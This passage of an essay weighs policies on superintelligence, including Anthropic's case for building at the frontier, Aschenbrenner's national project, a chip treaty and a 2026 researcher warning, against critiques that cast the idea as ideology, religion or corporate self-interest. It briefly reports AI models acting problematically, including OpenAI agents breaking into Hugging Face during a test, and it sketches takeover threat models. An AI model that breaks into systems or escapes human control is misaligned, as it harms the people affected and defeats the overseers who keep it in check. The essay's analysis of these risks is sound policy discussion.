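If someone is going to build superintelligence no matter what others do, the best available policy may be to make sure the right people build it first. Anthropic has long defended its work on these grounds, saying it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

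The argument works only if the careful company knows how to make superintelligence safe, or can find out in time. Some of Anthropic's researchers doubt this. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, thought the company was trying its best. But he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that nobody there yet had a plan for aligning a superintelligence (making its goals safe). If he is right, being first helps a careful company little unless it also gives the company more time to find such a plan.

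Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the US government to gain that time. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less. He thought the resulting military advantage would be decisive, and that no start-up could protect such systems from Chinese spies. He therefore expected the government to take charge of a national project, and wanted the United States and its allies to be far enough ahead to slow down when safety required it.

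This argument depends on the explosion. If research runs ten times as fast, a six-month lead amounts to five years of ordinary progress. This is why Aschenbrenner thought a small lead could decide so much, but it also gives the country behind a strong reason to act before the gap opens. It might spy, sabotage data centres or cut its own safety work, and the leader would then have less time to slow down. Aschenbrenner has to assume that the leader can stay far enough ahead without provoking any of this.

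RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, recommends a less definite commitment. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, as described in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), also aims at American advantage on the way to superintelligence. Because so much about the route is unknown, RAND wants the government to spend money on keeping its options open, including tools for seeing who has how much compute and for verifying future agreements. This suits an uncertain believer better than a crash programme does, because a government that can verify an agreement can still decide to compete, but after years of competing it may find nobody willing to sign one.

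Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urges people to take seriously a warning Anthropic issued the same month, but not to use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. One can accept everything Aschenbrenner says about the speed of AI progress and still agree with Chatham House, because his forecast does not show that the United States would use superintelligence well.

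### A treaty to stop

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject all of these programmes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not design their goals, so a superintelligence built by anything like current methods would have goals that leave no room for people. They expect this even if a careful company or a democratic state builds it. They propose an international treaty to monitor the most powerful chips and stop anyone from training more capable systems. They suggest a very low limit on unsupervised ownership, about eight of the best chips of 2024 per person. If a state refused to comply, they would accept military strikes on its data centres as a last resort.

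Yudkowsky himself argued against this kind of proposal in 2000, writing that outlawing such a technology would leave it to outlaws. The reply is that the treaty would bind every major power, and that advanced chips are easier to control than he expected nanotechnology to be. Only a few factories can make the chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

The harder problem is that better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for the same work. After another 700-fold gain like the one since GPT-2, a group with eight chips could do what now requires more than five thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban research into more efficient methods, though such research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

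Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a treaty does not strictly need an explosion. If every superintelligence built by current methods would kill everyone, one that took twenty years to develop would do so too. In *Why are we worried about ASI*, a forum discussion of artificial superintelligence, one participant complains of a "bait and switch" because, when asked what there is to fear without an explosion, people list small problems that society could deal with in normal ways. The complaint would be justified if slow progress let developers find and correct dangerous goals in weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those corrections would hold in much stronger systems. Supporters of the treaty therefore have to defend this claim about alignment, while the speed of progress mainly determines how soon governments would have to sign.

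### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and Clark of Anthropic. Stan reports that they wrote in a personal capacity (*The window for action may close*, 2026). GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in its summary that heads of government urgently need to understand and prepare for the possibility of an intelligence explosion (*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*).

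The warning starts from how much AI research is already automated. The share of research and development at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues then estimate how large an automated workforce could become. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

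It also estimates how fast progress might then accelerate. Averaging results from three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 in Jones's equation. With these values, and no shortage of chips or data, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at the present rate would take five weeks.

This is the weakest part of the case. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although economists usually expect researchers to get in one another's way. If λ were 0.6 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about three years. In two of the three subfields, the uncertainty range also includes values at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and say that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion. They argue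 that governments should prepare anyway, because the harm could be extreme and an explosion might leave too little time to write laws.

They describe three dangers. The first is that threats might grow faster than defences. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The second is that people who no longer do the research could lose the skill and the opportunity to notice its faults. A badly aligned system might then pass its own faults on to its successors. The third is that a company, a state or one branch of government might gain so much ability that the others could no longer restrain it.

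The paper asks governments to do three things:

- See what is happening. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast they are progressing and what goes wrong. Independent auditors could work inside them, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power stations.
- Be able to slow it down. Governments might limit how much capability can increase in a given period, prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and develop ways to verify international agreements.
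- Prepare for the effects. They would write emergency plans, fund medical defences, set limits on their own use of AI, and help citizens detect its misuse.

One reason outsiders might want such reports is that, according to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm.

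These requests fit none of the four programmes. Chan and colleagues assume only that the outcome could be very bad and that governments can influence it. They do not say that it will be good or bad by default, and they do not ask for a halt. This makes the warning easier for people with different expectations to support, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is when to use the power to pause.

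The second request could also make the third danger worse, because a government that can pause AI research has great power over the companies that do it. The paper itself gives the example of a badly designed law that lets a government slow down everyone except a company it favours. Independent auditors and published criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect, but they could not stop a government determined to ignore them.

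### If there is no explosion

Thorstad reports that belief in the singularity has already affected where people donate. It helped shift effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, away from global health and development and towards preventing catastrophes such as one from self-improving AI. If the belief is wrong, donors who moved their money because of it should reconsider.

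Thorstad still sees value in some related policies, such as a windfall clause, which would bind AI companies to share profits above a very high level. If an explosion let a few companies take over most of the world economy while wages collapsed, such clauses would be among the most important policies. If AI develops more slowly, he thinks they are still important but less urgent. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to pay a company to freeze one's body. Someone who expects machines to make it possible to copy minds into computers fairly soon has more reason to pay than someone who would have to trust the company to survive for two centuries.

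Thorstad also argues that without an intelligence explosion, the case for fearing human extinction is harder to make. A single AI system would be less likely to gain control of the world before rivals caught up. It would have to rely on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking and making money, and it is not obvious how these could destroy humanity when even all existing nuclear weapons probably could not. If the danger were far off, research on today's systems might be useless for later ones, and people in the future would have more knowledge and money to deal with the danger.

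The last point needs a further premise, since powerful AI could still arrive soon without an explosion. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very rapid technological development even if AI never enters a loop of self-improvement, compute stops growing soon and methods improve more slowly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The case for Aschenbrenner's national project depends on claims about speed, while the case for a windfall clause needs little more than the claim about direction.

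In his November essay, Smith doubts whether an explosion is the right thing to argue over. He observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. The danger that worries him most is that people will use AI to design diseases meant to kill, which natural diseases are not. Smith and Naam (2026) discuss this possibility in *AI biosecurity*. An AI system could help design such diseases without being able to improve itself, so Smith can share the concern with Naam, who thinks an explosion is not imminent. Medical defences against these diseases, which Chan and colleagues also request, would be worth having whether or not an explosion happens.

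Other policies could do harm if the forecast is wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make an ordinary technology more dangerous. Confining advanced AI to a few approved companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

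Some believers in an explosion share the worry about concentration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. These measures would help prevent a monopoly even if progress stayed slow. But they conflict with a treaty that bars everyone from training frontier systems, and wide access could make the biological attacks Smith describes easier. Believers therefore have to choose between safeguards, and they cannot tell from the forecast which danger is greater.

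Reporting requirements are easier to defend than a national project or a halt because they are less burdensome and would supply evidence about whether an explosion is coming. Narayanan would go further, although he thinks Anthropic's figures on automation do not show that an explosion is close. He expects people to remain necessary for work that nobody can specify as a task, and considers this good because it keeps them in control. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could end that control, so he would rather regulate that than the amount of compute a company uses. If he is right that such a loop is still far off, a rule against closing it would restrict companies very little today.

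## The charge that Singularitarianism is an ideology or a religion

Thorstad and Narayanan dispute the forecast itself, while other critics ask how people came to believe it. Some trace Singularitarianism to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and others to Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. Either account, if right, might explain why people believe S1, but it would not be a reason to think S1 true.

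### Seven movements under one name

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the case about eugenics in a 2024 paper for the journal First Monday. They wanted to know why companies spend so much on building artificial general intelligence when its builders do not even agree on a definition. Their answer is that the goal comes from seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, describes them roughly as follows:

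| Movement | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become something better than human | The word in 1957, the movement in the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can expand without limit, with help from free markets | 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a break in history | 1991 |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | 2010 |
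| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is one of the main things to reason about | 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible | 2011 |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than almost anything happening today | Late 2010s |

"Rationalism" here means the community that grew up around LessWrong, not the philosophical tradition of Descartes and Leibniz.

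According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres give four reasons in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for treating the movements as one bundle: they have common ancestors and many of the same members, they expect either a utopia or an apocalypse, they share discriminatory attitudes, and they have great influence in the technology industry.

The overlap in membership is easy to confirm. Yudkowsky was an Extropian, turned Singularitarianism into a movement and founded LessWrong. Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and supplied some of longtermism's founding arguments. Funding also linked these groups. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. He also backed DeepMind, whose founders approached him after the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding,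 and $500 million of that came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

This is good evidence that people who took a singularity seriously helped start and fund the leading AI companies, but weaker evidence that nobody would have pursued general AI without them. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities", and the first organized transhumanist group came more than thirty years later. Gebru and Torres can answer that researchers dropped such ambitions after their early promises failed, and that people from these movements revived them. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits.

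The same essay defines "TESCREAList" in two ways. The term first means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later it means anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. An effective altruist who reads LessWrong and gives only to malaria charities would meet the later definition without believing in a singularity. Evidence that many people belong to two of the movements therefore does not show that they hold the beliefs of all seven.

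### The descent from eugenics

The statistician Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted people he considered gifted to have more children and people he considered unfit to have fewer. From 1909 to 1979, California forcibly sterilized people whom officials judged unfit, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a model. The biologist Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Singularitarianism began among the Extropians, who were transhumanists.

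Gebru and Torres regard the modern movements as a second wave of eugenics that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that many of the old attitudes, including racism and ableism, "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

They have some ugly evidence for this. Torres found an old email to the Extropian list in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom apologized in 2023, but Torres complains that he did not withdraw the claim itself. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that took points away from people with an IQ of 100.

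Torres also quotes Bostrom's suggestion that humanity might evolve into a less brainy species if less intellectual people kept having more children. But the quotation leaves out what follows in Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, where he says that IQ scores have actually been rising and that human evolution is too slow for the problem to matter before other developments overtake it.

Defenders of transhumanism usually answer the charge of eugenics by saying that transhumanism leaves the choice to individuals. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes Max More's prediction that parents would choose their children's genes, with "no authoritarian government control over such choices". The lack of coercion is an important difference, because forced sterilization was among the worst things eugenicists did. It does not answer the whole charge,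 since people can make private choices out of the same contempt for disabled people that once motivated officials.

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about all of this, they have described the origins of a movement, not of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Good published that argument more than twenty years before the Extropians organized. Chalmers's premises do not include the claim that anyone should improve the human species, so someone could oppose every kind of human enhancement and still expect machines to design better machines.

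Gebru and Torres's main practical conclusion, that researchers should build systems with a well-defined purpose, also doesn't depend on the history. They argue that engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for, so no one can show that a system meant to do everything is safe. Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 for summarizing papers, solving mathematical problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

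Evaluators can test a general system for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, but they cannot list everything people will use it for. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, which makes the worry more serious. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on whether anyone at an AI company has heard of Galton.

### Intelligence as a way of ranking people

The philosopher Stephen Cave comes closer to the explosion argument, because he examines the history of the word "intelligence". In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he argues that the concept carries values from its long use to justify some people's rule over others. Aristotle held that people able to plan were natural masters and those fit only to carry out the plans were natural slaves. Men later used claims about superior reason to exclude women from public life, and Europeans used them to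 defend colonial rule. Galton and his successors tried to measure the supposed differences. In the United States, officials used intelligence tests to help decide whom to sterilize.

Cave thinks this history affects what people expect from AI. If people learn to associate intelligence with dominance, they are likely to assume that a more intelligent machine would dominate them. His suggestion is plausible because Singularitarians have illustrated the gap between superhuman minds and people by using animals, which people dominate. Vinge compared it to the gap between people and animals, and Chalmers compared it to the gap between a person and a mouse.

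But a Singularitarian doesn't have to assume that the intelligent deserve to rule, or that they always do. The argument for an explosion depends on machines being good at designing machines. The fear of losing control depends on machines having abilities that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion, which could work whether or not anyone thought the machine was entitled to use them. Cave still gives Singularitarians a good reason to name the abilities they mean, and to stop treating "intelligence" as enough to explain why a machine would end up in charge.

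### Apocalyptic AI

The comparison with religion has its most careful advocate in Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies. He developed it in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, restate his view that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. The structure has four parts:

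- The world is divided in two, into mind and body, or software and hardware.
- People are alienated in their present state, because biological brains learn slowly and die.
- A glorious new world of computation will overcome this.
- People will live in that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Geraci also finds a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the arrival of the New Jerusalem. In the machine version, technology first creates a paradise on Earth, and then machine life replaces biological life.

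Syed Mustafa Ali, a contributor to the same symposium, objected that Geraci had left out race and colonialism. *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines the two criticisms, arguing that fear of an apocalypse spurs AI developers to build superintelligence first, and that the humanity they hope to save does not really include Black and marginalized people.

Other writers go further than Geraci. Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, says that AI "has long since become a religion" because of how people talk about it, not because they worship machines. Her examples include Altman's phrase "magical intelligence in the sky". The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) interprets the repeated "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto as a creed. By contrast, the theologian Peter Kirchschlaeger argues in the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026) that AI lacks an essential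 element of religion, a personal relationship with the divine. By that standard, some forms of Buddhism would not be religions either. Whether Singularitarianism counts as a religion depends on the definition, so checking the particular resemblances is more useful.

### The rapture, checked

MacLeod's joke about a "rapture of the nerds" combines three of them. In the rapture, as many evangelical Christians imagine it, Jesus will soon take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. A Singularitarian who fitted the joke would expect the Singularity soon, hope to escape the limits of the body, and belong to a chosen group.

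The comparison with religion fits well on imminence, since "soon" is part of S1 and both Vinge and the young Yudkowsky named dates. But Vinge also described what would prove him wrong, which prophets seldom do, and Chalmers accepted a timescale of centuries.

Transcendence fits some Singularitarians very well and others hardly at all. Kurzweil wrote that "we will transcend our frail bodies" and that our descendants would wake up the universe. His 2005 book includes a conversation with Bill Gates in which he agreed that people needed a new religion, since a main role of the old ones had been to make sense of death, but elsewhere in the book he denied that being a Singularitarian was a matter of faith. One of Yudkowsky's nine principles is "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) quotes an earlier text in which the teenage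 Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) lists immortality among Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity.

Good opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. This is a kind of salvation, but his argument for an explosion does not rely on it. Chalmers's argument includes no promise of eternal life. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes the superintelligence that believers expect as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent". That description may fit some sales pitches, but Chalmers set consciousness aside and Ord warned against treating the result of an explosion as all-knowing.

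The idea of an elect fits Singularitarianism least well. Torres quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who once worked with Yudkowsky, as saying that "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers" must save the world. This is self-important, but it gives these people the job of saving others, unlike the elect, whom God saves in the rapture. Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism also forbade Singularitarians from leaving everyone else behind.

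Torres thinks the movements arose because some twentieth-century atheists found that their lives lacked the meaning and hope religion offers. Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make a community a religion.

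### How far the bundle holds together

Brennan's essay, which appeared in the magazine Asterisk, is also the fullest reply to Gebru and Torres. Brennan grants that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both want voters to choose their leaders. Knowing what Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume makes their argument much easier for an outsider to follow.

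Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a shared creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. James Hughes, the left-wing transhumanist who criticized the Extropians in 2002, has argued in a co-written essay that the TESCREAL thesis is a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies.

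Torres answers this in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), comparing the disputes to a family quarrel among people "who share most everything else" and describing the bundle as big enough for a "clash of eschatologies" (rival beliefs about how the world ends). People who share an ideology can disagree, but if the same ideology can lead one person to demand a worldwide ban on advanced AI and another to compare delay to murder, we learn little about which policies someone will support from knowing that they hold it. Torres, who rejects the whole bundle, favours a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is.

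Torres fears above all that longtermists will sacrifice people now alive for the sake of trillions who might live later. Brennan answers that the real dispute is over facts, because whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might wipe out humanity within thirty years. This is slightly overstated, since a person's values also determine how much they would give up to reduce a small risk. But it is true of S2, which does not depend on counting future people. A serious chance that a machine will kill the eight billion people now alive is enough to justify preparing for it.

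Others have questioned the critics' own motives and the origins of their ideas. Brennan thinks Torres's attack ultimately comes from a complete rejection of technological progress, and quotes Torres's call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Gebru and Torres's own method to them, tracing their talk of millenarianism (the expectation of a coming perfect age) to arguments among theologians in the early and middle twentieth century. Torres is a former longtermist who turned against the movement, and Asterisk has ties to effective altruism. Each side can therefore accuse the other of bias, but neither accusation helps determine whether AI research will keep accelerating.

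### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Galton, who coined "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and he used it to study heredity. Medical researchers who use correlations today are not committed to his politics, and their results are no less reliable because of him.

For the most part, Gebru and Torres do not commit this fallacy. They ask why companies pursue general AI, and answering a question about motives requires looking at people and their history. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, reports a stronger conclusion: some people in AI ethics think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on making advanced AI safe. The claim about intellectual legitimacy needs a further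 argument, beyond an account of the researchers' motives and history.

The moral part is easier to defend. Measurements can correct a biased forecast, but they can't settle what would count as a good outcome of a singularity. If a small group with a history of ranking people by IQ decides what S2 should aim at, everyone else has good reason to ask whose welfare the group has in mind. Brennan also thinks the discussion needs more people who weren't obsessive readers of science fiction as teenagers.

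The origin of a belief does sometimes count against it. Suppose a woman reads 20°C on a thermometer, then learns that its needle rusted in place years ago. The room may well be at 20°C, but the thermometer would have given that reading at any temperature, so it no longer gives her a reason to think so. Someone who makes a debunking argument likewise tries to show that people would have held a belief whether or not it was true. If the argument succeeds, those people lose their justification for the belief, but the belief has not been proved false, and they can regain their justification by finding independent evidence for it.

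Debunking also comes in degrees. Suppose you think an intelligence explosion has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and you learn that a well-informed friend believes in it. Your estimate should rise to 25 per cent if your friend is three times as likely to believe this when an explosion is coming as when it isn't, but stay at 10 per cent if your friend is equally likely to believe it either way.

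### What the test does to the explosion claim

Some reasons for believing S1 fail the test badly. The clearest case is the charts of historical milestones, because a chart drawn in almost any century would have seemed to show a singularity approaching. Anyone who believes S1 because of such a chart would have believed it even if no singularity were coming.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones people were still making. This suggests that forecasters chose a number of years that felt right, with little evidence to guide them. But the study also counts against the popular explanation that people predicted AI because they hoped it would save them from death. If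 that were so, they should tend to place its arrival just within their own expected lifetimes, and Armstrong and Sotala found no such tendency.

That explanation also has trouble accounting for Yudkowsky's change of mind. If the hope of immortality had produced his belief in an explosion, the belief should have weakened when he lost the hope. Instead he still expected an explosion, but came to think it would kill him. A critic could say that doom meets the same emotional need as paradise. Beth Singler, who contributed to the same symposium as Geraci, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the fear. But if anxiety can explain belief in paradise and belief in doom equally well, it could explain nearly any strong opinion about AI, including the opinion that Singularitarianism is a cult.

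Good's argument is harder to debunk because readers can examine each step without trusting him. But the confidence of its early defenders adds nothing to it. When Good wrote "unquestionably" in 1965, and when Yudkowsky planned for 2010, nobody had measured the returns to AI research. Both men would have been just as sure of an explosion if those returns had been far too low to sustain one.

The evidence from 2026 passes the test much more easily, because it depends on what AI is actually doing. METR could have found that progress at Anthropic had not sped up, and Google DeepMind reported roughly that about its own progress. But the results are too imprecise to show whether the loop can sustain itself, which leaves plenty of room for hope and fear to influence people's judgements. A debunking argument therefore still has force against anyone who is certain that progress will keep accelerating,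 but much less against someone who thinks an explosion is likely enough to prepare for.

People who dismiss the idea have to pass the same test. If their only reason is that it sounds like the rapture, they would dismiss it even if an intelligence explosion were about to happen.

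## The charge that the claim serves those who build AI

The expectation of an intelligence explosion now influences where investors put their money and which laws governments consider. Some critics think it mostly benefits the companies that build AI. O’Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the widest-ranging version of this charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema. He calls the warnings of AI company leaders "politics masked as predictions". His arguments about inevitability, power, profit and distraction each depend on different facts.

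### Inevitability

The argument about inevitability runs:

1. Whether anyone builds superintelligence depends on what people decide about money, research and law.
2. AI companies talk as if it were coming whatever anyone decides.
3. People who believe this stop asking whether anyone should build it.
4. So this talk takes a decision away from the public.

The first premise is true, and Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, explains that people overlook it because of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops independently of human control and drives social change. Optimists and pessimists about general AI both tend to assume that it is coming, and argue only about whether people will like it. Davis answers that people make every technology for their own purposes, so we can always ask whose purposes those are.

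O'Sullivan describes how the assumption could become self-fulfilling. Investors fund general AI because it seems near, researchers join the companies because they think the future is taking shape there, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI then run short of money and staff. But if belief in S1 attracts the money that makes S1 true, he has found a reason to expect it to come true. Belief isn't enough on its own, though, because it doesn't make good ideas easier to find.

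He also complains that people have predicted for decades that human-level AI is five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to justify investment but too distant for anyone to be held accountable. Much of the record fits this complaint, but the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 does not, because anyone will soon be able to check it.

The second premise is only partly true. Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would. But under S1 it is only likely, and Chalmers thought a decision not to build AI+ was among the most probable defeaters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for laboratories across the industry to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people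 who build AI and the societies that govern it, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

This answers the charge of fatalism about outcomes. It answers O'Sullivan less well, who wants the public to decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Amodei notes that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and he emphasizes how they should build it.

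A claim about competition underlies this. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats a statement by Anthropic that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the US government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development.

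A company that says "someone will build it anyway" may be right that stopping alone would not prevent the technology, but wrong to assume that companies could not all stop together. Spectators at a football match are in a similar position when the front rows stand up. Anyone behind who sits down alone sees nothing, yet everyone could sit and still see if they all sat down together. The critics have a strong case against any company that uses this excuse and then opposes joint limits, but a much weaker one against a company that sincerely asks for them.

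### Power

The argument about power can accept that people still have a choice. It concerns who makes it:

1. If superintelligence is near and dangerous, the public seems to need experts who can build it safely.
2. A few companies present themselves as those experts.
3. The public cannot vote these companies out.
4. So belief in the claim moves power to people who do not answer to the public.

O'Sullivan says the companies have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the problem is the goal itself. When engineers try to build autonomous systems that outperform people, rather than tools that help people work together, money and decision-making tend to end up with an engineering elite.

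Davis goes furthest, arguing that general AI could help make corporations the highest authority over social life. He mentions Google's self-sufficient barges, Peter Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any government's territory, and Larry Page's funding of research into privately owned city-states. These projects suggest that some executives would like to escape governments, but they are poor evidence about AI, since someone could want to escape governments without wanting a superintelligence. Davis himself calls the outcome he fears possible but not probable.

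The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are better evidence. The company's non-profit board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no formal say over the board, offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the interests of capital prevail when they conflict with talk of saving humanity. This is a single case, and people still argue about whether the board acted wisely. But the board existed to put the public interest ahead of profit, and it could not keep the chief executive it had dismissed from returning.

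The companies' position is weakest where it moves from expertise to authority. Knowing how to build a system does not give anyone the right to decide whether everyone else should live with it. O'Sullivan points out that citizens can debate predictive policing without knowing how a neural network learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines. A believer in S1 has more reason than a sceptic to want outside control, because the more a system might be able to do, the more dangerous it is to leave it to its owner. Chan and colleagues listed this concentration of power among the dangers of an explosion.

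Anthropic has offered some outside control. Amodei's September plan had three steps, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). In the first, outside evaluators such as METR would work inside the company with a desk, an access badge and a laptop. Vonk notes that only this step was a commitment, and that the other two were requests to everyone else. By November Amodei was proposing five principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

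Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit oneself. Whether the accusation is fair depends on the rule. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million, so the audit would protect the larger company. A speed limit on the most advanced systems, which the same law might include, could do the opposite, since it would restrain the leaders first and give their rivals time to catch up.

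### Profit

The argument about profit is the simplest:

1. Investors pay more for a company that they think may soon build superintelligence.
2. The heads of AI companies gain when investors pay more.
3. So they have a motive to promote the claim whether or not it is true.
4. So their word alone is weak evidence for it.

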